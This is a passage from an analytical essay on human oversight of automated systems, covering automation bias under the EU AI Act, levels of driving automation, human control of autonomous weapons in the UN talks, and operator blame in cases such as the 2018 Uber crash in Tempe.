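The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which the law need not do. The Act's two-person check for face recognition makes more sense when accepting a false match and rejecting a true one are counted separately. Suppose that 5 per cent of matches are false and that each checker is as good as the loan officer in the example. With one checker, 3 per cent of all matches would lead to action against the wrong person. With two who judge independently, the share falls to 1.8 per cent, because both must accept a false match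 before anyone acts on it. They would also reject about 4 per cent of the true matches, which raises the total number of errors slightly above what the machine makes alone. A legislature can reasonably accept that if it thinks stopping an innocent person is worse than missing a suspect. However, the gain depends on the checkers judging independently, and two people who look at the same two similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

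### Training, warnings and explanations

Article 14 relies on awareness and understanding to limit over-reliance. Skitka tested several ways of doing this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same simulator as before. All of them learned that the aid was fallible. Some were also told that they must verify its instructions, and others learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction.

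Teaching students about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not their errors of omission. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. Neither an instruction to verify nor the prompt on the screen made a reliable difference. This is some of the best evidence for the Act's wording, since knowledge of the bias helped where a bare command did not. But the students took the test straight after the lesson, and the loan officer has to "remain aware" for years.

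In Skitka's study, adding a second person did not help either. This result does not transfer directly to the biometric check, because the Act requires two separate confirmations, whereas Skitka's pairs watched one screen together and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result is still a good reason not to let the two checkers sit side by side and agree.

The clinicians in the knee experiment had more preparation than many overseers will get. They learned how accurate the AI was, saw examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses, and were told not to rely on it completely, especially when it displayed low confidence. It still misled them in 132 readings. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all 20 denied being misled by it, which suggests that people can know about automation bias without recognizing it in themselves.

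Patel, in the medical newsletter AI-Rx, reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those who received correct advice. As Patel describes it, the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to such errors. It does not establish his conclusion that education cannot solve the problem, because both groups had the training and untrained doctors might have done worse.

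Explanations give the reviewer something to check, but they did not reduce the harm from a biased AI model when Jabbour and colleagues tested them in 2023 using written descriptions of hospital patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

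Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied a more familiar kind of explanation, a list of sources, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They asked each of 46 doctors 16 questions on skin disease. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

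| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When citations seemed to support the AI's answer, doctors made better use of good advice but were much worse at resisting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions. A wrong answer that is close to the truth is easier to support with a real source, and it would also be more tempting without one. The numbers in the bottom row are also small. Still, the doctors who saw no support almost never gave up a right answer, which suggests that they were reading the sources and using them. A regulator therefore needs to know how often an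 explanation looks convincing when the output is wrong, which can't be learned from whether users find the explanations helpful.

Another approach changes what the reviewer sees instead of trying to change how she thinks. Wang and colleagues found that the AI's intermediate scores were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Using readings they already had, they estimated that hiding the diagnosis in that range would reduce misleading events by 41.7 per cent, but they did not test this on new clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, a 2026 simulation study, found that withholding predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the machine, but that showing everything was better when the machine was more accurate. A settled list of remedies is unlikely soon.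 *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 review of other reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing whether they work.

Reviewers also need time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks were happier with their approach. The workshops recorded how participants felt but did not measure how many errors they caught. Still, the findings suggest that an employer who wants real oversight has to say which errors matter and allow time to find them.

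### Whether anyone can enforce a duty to "remain aware"

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, and they find little in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one. An opinion of the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI over their own judgement, and that having a human in the loop is not always a feasible way to correct this. It also cited experiments as evidence that AI designed for a supporting role can end up with more autonomy than its designers intended. The final text kept the term "automation bias" but dropped the reference to experiments.

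The wording requires very little of the provider, who must only enable the overseer to remain aware of a "possible tendency". A paragraph in the user manual might be enough, and the provider would not have to show that anyone relied on the system less as a result. Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The software company has to make awareness possible, but the bias appears in the bank, which decides how many files the loan officer reviews in an hour and what happens to her if she disagrees with the system too often. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, add that the Act has few provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight and none on how long a person should continue doing it. The vigilance research suggests that the length of a shift matters a good deal.

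Proving that a system misled its overseer is harder still. Researchers could count how often this happened in the knee experiment because they knew the correct diagnosis and had each clinician's unaided answer. An authority that investigates a refused loan or a rejected asylum claim has neither. Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, and the overseer may sincerely deny any influence, as the clinicians did. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, says Article 14 sets a standard of capability that regulators cannot observe. They can see that the bank appointed someone and trained her, but this is poor evidence that she catches errors. Bauer expects that until late 2027 contracts will settle the question, if anything does, through providers' promises to pay when oversight fails.

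This objection applies most strongly to single cases. An authority does not need to know what one loan officer was thinking if it can find out how she and her colleagues perform over several hundred files, some containing known errors. Such a test can measure both shares in the formula, the errors caught and the correct outputs overturned, and aviation and medicine already use similar methods. As a step in this direction, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and want both providers and deployers to be responsible for that bias. Standards can change faster than a statute, which is an advantage when the evidence is this unsettled.

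Ben Green is more critical in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), his survey of more than forty such policies. Some forbid or restrict fully automated decisions, others stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's recommendation, and others demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these depend on people overseeing algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they cannot. He also thinks the policies cause harm, because they reassure the public about algorithms that governments should perhaps not be using, and let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

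Green's claim about what people cannot do is too broad for the medical evidence, since the knee clinicians removed most of the AI's errors, but his proposal does not depend on that claim. Under the proposal, an agency could go ahead if it showed that its reviewers perform like those clinicians. If they perform like Skitka's students, it would have to redesign the work or stop claiming that a person is checking.

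Corrêa and colleagues defend the requirement because they think a human check is better than none, though they accept that overseers may rely too heavily on AI, lack time, or know too little to challenge it. They also value it for reasons other than accuracy, such as the empathy of a teacher who finds out why a student is failing. Such reasons, like arguments from dignity, can support keeping a human decision-maker even if she catches few errors, but they do not support telling the public that she is there to catch them.

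Rules that depend on case-by-case review may be less effective for newer, faster systems. Baum and Laux warn that AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions by themselves, may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to correct each action. They suggest that people instead set limits in advance on what the agents may do, then inspect the results and revise the limits. The loan officer's bank might decide beforehand that the system may approve small loans alone but never refuse one, and then check a sample every week. The loan officer would review far fewer files and would have time to form her own opinion of each before seeing the machine's recommendation.

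## The assumption that tasks can be divided cleanly between person and machine

A bank that lets its software approve small loans but leaves every refusal to its staff has divided a job between person and machine. Rules for cars and weapons often rely on similar divisions. Fitts's list encouraged engineers to treat work as separate tasks, each assigned to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. But tasks can affect one another even when the person and the machine have separate controls. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) gives the example of a pilot who controls the angle of the aircraft's nose by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. When the throttle changes the speed, the nose tends to rise or fall, and the pilot has to correct it.

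### From undersea robots to traffic law

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. At level 1 the person decides, and the computer at most carries out the decision. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it will do, in time for the person to stop it. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

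SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J3016, a scale of driving automation for cars, in 2014. NHTSA had issued its own scale in 2013 but switched to SAE's in 2016.

| Level | SAE's name | What the person does while the system is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls the speed, and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Watches the road and the system, and intervenes when necessary |
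| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, within the conditions the system is designed for |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

Several of Sheridan and Verplank's levels specify what the computer tells the person, and when. The levels used for cars specify much less about this, apart from the request to take over at Level 3.

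### The case against the car levels

Canellas and Haga object that the levels of automation for cars describe only the machine. They ask the reader to imagine a two-person assignment in which only the teammate has the instructions. The teammate may stop at any moment without notice, the reader must then finish the work immediately, and any failure will be entirely the reader's fault.

This criticism applies more to the names of the levels than to their definitions. The definition of Level 2 gives the driver a long list of duties. Its weakness is that it assigns tasks without regard to whether a person can do them or what help she needs. It has the driver perform "the remainder" of the driving. Engineers call this leftover allocation, and, as in Bainbridge's chemical plant, the leftover tasks may not make a sensible job.

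Canellas and Haga also point out that the manufacturer decides the level. According to J3016, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer intends the system to do. Two cars could therefore drive identically and have different levels, because one manufacturer intends its driver to watch the road and the other does not. A single car can also offer features at several levels, so the driver's duties may change during a journey.

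Sheridan has criticised this use of his idea. Canellas and Haga quote him as writing in 2018 that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and that NHTSA's car categories do not suit their context. Feigh and Pritchett add that a level can be a poor guide to who is in control. A system at a low level may only suggest an action, but the suggestion is in effect an order if the operator is too busy to judge it. An operator may also constantly override a system at a high level.

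### A vocabulary with legal effects

J3016 is a vocabulary meant to help engineers communicate clearly, and it imposes no requirements on anyone. That is a good defence of SAE, but lawmakers have since attached requirements to the vocabulary. Canellas and Haga noted in 2020 that Level 2 was the highest level many American states allowed without formal regulation.

California wrote J3016 into its rules for testing autonomous vehicles, which required a permit for Levels 3 to 5 but not for Level 2. In late 2020 Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its software for driving on city streets was a Level 2 feature and would remain one after release, so it needed no permit. The department accepted this at first, then said in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order also set different duties for Level 2 systems and for Levels 3 to 5. Under rules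 like these, a manufacturer can reduce its obligations by declaring that the driver will supervise, whether or not drivers do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this problem without using the levels or replacing them with another scale. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government decides whether a vehicle can do this safely and legally. However its manufacturer describes it, a car that needs a driver to monitor it fails the test.

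### Five requirements for dividing work

Feigh and Pritchett reviewed decades of research, much of it on aircraft, and derived five requirements that any division of work between people and machines should meet. They do not claim that one division is best for every kind of operation. Applied to a driver using Level 2 assistance, the requirements raise a different problem each time:

1. **Each party must be capable of every task it receives.** The driver can steer and brake. She is much worse at watching a reliable machine for a long time.
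2. **Each party must be capable of all its tasks together.** She may have almost nothing to do for an hour, then have to spot a hazard, choose a response and carry it out within seconds. She might manage each of these tasks separately and still fail at the combination.
3. **The division must work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.** Sharing the driving creates new tasks, such as keeping track of whether the automatic steering is on, which some drivers in the Autopilot crashes had switched off by accident.
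4. **The division must suit the way the work changes from moment to moment.** In low sun, for example, she may have to take over just when driving is hardest.
5. **Designers must choose the division deliberately.** A manufacturer can plan the driver's role with care, but a definition that gives her "the remainder" does not require it to.

Feigh and Pritchett want designers to decide how to divide tasks between person and machine before they build anything. Once a company has paid for the technology, it may find redesign too expensive and try to fix a poor division with procedures and training instead. Tesla's 2023 recall was a similar late repair.

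A regulator can use the requirements to decide what to ask a manufacturer, but they include no pass mark. "Reasonable teamwork" is no more precise than "at all times". A regulator could make it precise with a test, such as switching off the steering unexpectedly and measuring how many drivers notice within two seconds, but someone would still have to decide how many is enough. Feigh and Pritchett also warn that many problems appear only in detailed simulation or in real use. An inspector who has only a list of who does what will miss them.

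### Who engages the target

Canellas and Haga had already applied this approach to autonomous weapons. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive that divides such weapons into three classes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

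Campaigners wanted a rule to preserve what they called meaningful human control. In a paper for the British organisation Article 36, Roff and Moyes explain that "meaningful" mainly signals that governments and others still have to define the concept together. Two definitions had become prominent by 2015. Article 36 asked for an operator with "adequate contextual information" and for "a positive action by a human operator" to begin an attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness", "active cognitive participation in the attack", enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack quickly.

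The wording makes it hard to tell how far the two organisations disagree. Canellas and Haga (2015), in *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation*, broke the definitions and the three classes into functions and listed who performs each one. The table below simplifies that comparison.

| | Selecting the target | Engaging the target | Stopping the attack |
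|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Person | Weapon | Not specified |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Person can intervene |
| Autonomous weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Not specified |
| Article 36's definition | Person, with adequate information | Person | Not specified |
| ICRAC's definition | Person, with full awareness | Person | Person must be able to |

Canellas and Haga concluded that if either definition became law, weapons in all three classes would be illegal. Both definitions require a person to control the engagement, but the directive assigns that function to the weapon in every class.

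### Whether the list settles anything

The comparison turned an argument about a vague adjective into one about a single function, but its conclusion depends on what "engage" means. Suppose a pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile, which steers itself to the target. Under the directive, the missile engages the aircraft. But the pilot pressed the trigger, which looks much like the "positive action" that Article 36 requires. If the list had separate rows for launching the missile and steering it, this semi-autonomous weapon would probably satisfy that part of Article 36's definition. The conclusion that everything would be illegal comes partly from treating launching and steering as one function.

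Even if the result is right, people can draw opposite conclusions from it. A government might decide that the definitions are too strict, because armed forces have used homing missiles for decades with little controversy, while a campaigner might decide that the directive is too permissive. Canellas and Haga acknowledge that their approach concerns performance rather than ethics, and would be useful whether governments banned or regulated fully autonomous weapons.

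One German system protects vehicles from incoming missiles by firing back in less than 400 milliseconds. Nobody can deliberate in that time, so a law that requires deliberation before every shot would ban the system. Feigh and Pritchett's first requirement would instead assign the firing to the machine. Research on reaction times can rule out the compromise in which an operator supposedly approves each shot, but it cannot settle whether a government should give up the weapon or the requirement to deliberate.

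The answer depends on why anyone wants human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the requirement "little more than an empty box", and proposed to fill it by looking at the objections to autonomous weapons. In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three:

- The weapons could not follow the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.
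- Nobody might be accountable for what the weapons do.
- A machine that decides to kill a person violates human dignity.

Each objection supports a different division of work. If the concern is compliance with the laws of war, experiments could compare the errors made by people, machines and combinations of the two, and the best division might leave the operator with little to do. If the concern is accountability, some person must have enough knowledge and authority to answer for the attack, though she might exercise that authority before launch. If the concern is dignity, a person must make the decision even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Function allocation can help a great deal with compliance and somewhat with accountability, but performance tests cannot resolve the objection from dignity.

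Some writers reject the idea that control is just one item on a list of functions to divide between person and machine. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, argues that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to limit civilian harm. They may meet that duty by relying on an autonomous weapon in some circumstances, but may need to be closely involved in others. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in an engineering magazine, treats the debate as "really a discussion about role allocation", and its subtitle raises the alternative of "meaningful human certification". Under such an approach, the important human decision would come before the battle, when someone judges whether the weapon is good enough to use.

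Scholars also disagree about how technical a treaty should be. Rebecca Crootof argues that engineers' finer distinctions about autonomy are useful in research but "unnecessarily precise for a legal document". Canellas and Haga reply that vague terms let each government and manufacturer decide what "adequate" information is, and that someone acting in bad faith could follow the letter of the law while ignoring its purpose. United Nations negotiations have since given their reply some support.

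### The wording of the UN text

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch drafted possible elements of an agreement. The draft's references to human control changed repeatedly.

A November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025 the chair asked whether a person could exercise such control before the weapon selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The question raises the homing missile problem on a larger scale, because an officer who releases a weapon over an area has made a decision but may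 not know what it will hit.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The next month, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that in this draft the group asked states to preserve human control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack it. The group had also deleted a passage asking states to make the weapons' effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them. The July 2026 draft again contained such a requirement, and the ICRC (2026) supported it. The group had also added specific measures to the paragraph on human judgement and control, and the ICRC regarded these measures as practical guidance for operations.

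The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, one day after a revised draft listed on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the convention's 128 members had agreed on a text defining the weapons. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch also regretted, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

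The experts avoided the main weakness of J3016 in their definition. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of". The group considered but did not adopt proposals to base it on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon outside the definition by declaring that an operator is meant to choose the targets.

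The chair also explained when a person, rather than the weapon, has selected the target. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they send the weapon to find anything in a category, and it decides which objects to attack, the definition covers it. The definition therefore depends on who selects the target rather than who engages it, so a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft seems to fall outside it. The governments settled by agreement a question that the 2015 analysis had identified but could not resolve.

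The adopted text does not settle what control requires. Delegates quoted its wording as "control and human judgment", where earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government might be able to count limits built into the software as control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Russia told the later meeting that human control is important but that states should decide what form it takes. Under those readings, a government could meet the requirement even if the operator had neither the time nor the information to change the outcome.

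### The November 2026 decision and American policy

The convention's members met again in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. They agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that the talks would continue until 2028 because Russia had blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

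Both countries had said in March that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in an article carried by ThePrint. In November the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. US policy avoids the word "control". The Defense Department's directive, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

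The experts drafting the new rules could use Feigh and Pritchett's requirements to make "control" testable. For a weapon that an operator supervises, they could require each government to show, in realistic exercises, how many attacks she can follow at once, how long she needs to recognise a wrong target, and how often she stops the attack in time. Governments would still have to agree on acceptable results, and on whether to permit weapons too fast for anyone to supervise. They might also refuse to share the results. Türkiye has already insisted that the text must not require states to disclose proprietary technology, source code or training data.

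## The assumption that the operator can fairly be held responsible

A rule that requires someone to watch a machine, take over from it or check its output usually also holds her responsible for the result. The American rule that holds the pilot in command responsible for a flight applies even to a remote pilot on the ground, as the engineer Amy Pritchett pointed out in a talk reported by Aerospace America. Such a rule gives victims and prosecutors a person to hold to account. It is fair only if that person could have changed what happened, and research on vigilance and takeover times gives reason to doubt that she always could.

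### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) draws on two accidents to argue that an operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control.

Other people had helped create the conditions for the accident at Three Mile Island before the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. A filter had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two days before the accident, a worker left valves closed after a routine test, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The room also had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks,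 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The automation handed control to the pilots and withdrew the protection that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could feel the other's movements through the controls, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Once the wings met the air at an extreme angle, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, less than five minutes after the sensors froze. Airbus already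 knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the crew.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has worked as certified, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

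Three Mile Island supports the idea better than the Air France crash does. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked vital information, while Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough to recover, though years of monitoring automated aircraft had prepared them badly. Official investigators also looked beyond the operators, to control room design at Three Mile Island and to training and cockpit feedback in the Air France crash. The evidence is strongest on newspapers and public opinion, and Elish says the article concerns perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

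Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard of the problem. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and she was visibly in a position to act.

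### Counting mismatches in a cockpit

Engineers can apply a related idea before anyone is hurt. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as the requirement to carry out a task, and responsibility as accountability for its outcome, whether to an organisation, a regulator or a court. An authority-responsibility mismatch occurs when one party has the authority and another the responsibility, a problem the paper credits David Woods with identifying in 1985. The responsible party then has to find out what the other is doing, watch it and perhaps step in, which is work that a list of who performs each task leaves out.

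In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA, Johnson used a computer model of an airliner coming in to land. The model breaks the flight into functions, such as controlling the heading or following a route's waypoints. Johnson counted the mismatches, which are functions that the automation performs but the pilot is responsible for.

| Cockpit arrangement | Mismatched functions | Count |
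|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Descent path, waypoints, communication with air traffic control | 3 |
| Mostly automated | Descent path, waypoints | 2 |
| Mixed | Waypoints | 1 |
| Mostly manual | None | 0 |

The number of mismatches depends on a legal assumption. Johnson assumes that regulators have certified the automation to control heading, airspeed and vertical speed, and so treats it as responsible for them in all four arrangements. The federal rule on the pilot in command has no exception for certified automation. If the pilot is also responsible for those three functions, the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3, and even the mostly manual cockpit has mismatches.

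Johnson then simulated flights to see how much work each arrangement created. The pilot needed about 543 actions on average in the highly automated cockpit and 773 in the mostly manual one, but the flights varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. Monitoring made up most of the work in the highly automated cockpit. When the simulated pilot had too much to do, she usually dropped monitoring first. This is partly because Johnson gave most monitoring a low priority, but a busy person may well do her own task before checking someone else's.

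A mismatch is not unfair in itself. Employers answer for much of what their staff do at work, but they also choose, train and supervise those staff and profit from their work. An operator, by contrast, seldom chooses the software she answers for, and she can't retrain it.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 Rafaela Vasquez was working for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, as the operator of a self-driving test car, a modified Volvo. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber gave its operators these tasks:

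- Monitor the road and the driving system.
- Keep both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.
- Notice unusual events and record them on a tablet.
- Take control in an emergency.

Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat and done the recording. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars.

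On the evening of 18 March, the car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Keeps changing the classification | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
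| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, starts to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber added the one-second delay because the system raised false alarms, and the delay was supposed to give the operator time to act. After the delay, the car would brake hard if that could prevent the collision, but not if it could only make the impact less severe.

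Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking during self-driving, because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that a standard Volvo would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced its speed.

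Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to avoid the collision. Vasquez told them she had been using the tablet, but its data ruled this out. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

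Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance.

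The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its ranking of causes does not settle who deserved punishment.

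### One conviction

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. Maricopa County's prosecutors passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because they had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to Jones Day (2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), cleared the company of criminal liability without explaining why. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

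Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time, NHPR reported.

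Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had more than a little control, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and the research on vigilance does not explain away her decision to stream a television show. But Uber had removed the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking, which left her as almost the only safeguard, and it knew from its own checks that operators used their phones. An attentive operator had several seconds to respond in this crash, so her responsibility does not depend on whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, the question raised in the Arizona State Law Journal. It is harder to defend Uber's expectation that someone alone in a car would stay attentive on a route she had already covered 73 times.

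### When a lapse is foreseeable

Canellas and Haga take a test for cases like this from American negligence law. A designer can be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. For Tempe, the argument would run as follows:

1. Uber could have kept the second operator or monitored its operators in real time. It did both after the crash.
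2. Experiments had shown since at least 1993 that people with something else to do often miss the failures of reliable automation.
3. Either precaution would probably have helped. A colleague in the next seat could have told Vasquez to put the phone away, or braked the company's confidence in her by reporting it.
4. Her lapse therefore does not clear Uber, because it is the very thing the precaution was meant to guard against.

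To be liable for a foreseeable crash, a designer must also have had a reasonable precaution available. Carmakers can foresee that some drivers will speed or drink, and courts do not hold them liable for every such crash. Research on attention provides little evidence about what precautions cost. The argument is unusually strong for Tempe because Uber already had the cameras. It also allows for the operator's own fault, since Canellas and Haga say only that drivers were "not exclusively to blame".

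Manufacturers reply that the driver knew the limits and accepted the duty. After Walter Huang died in his Tesla in 2018, the company said that moral and legal liability depend on "a broken promise", and that it had broken none, because Huang knew Autopilot was imperfect and the car had warned him. This argument has some merit. A driver who understands a warning and ignores it has made a choice. Vasquez was also trained and paid to watch the road.

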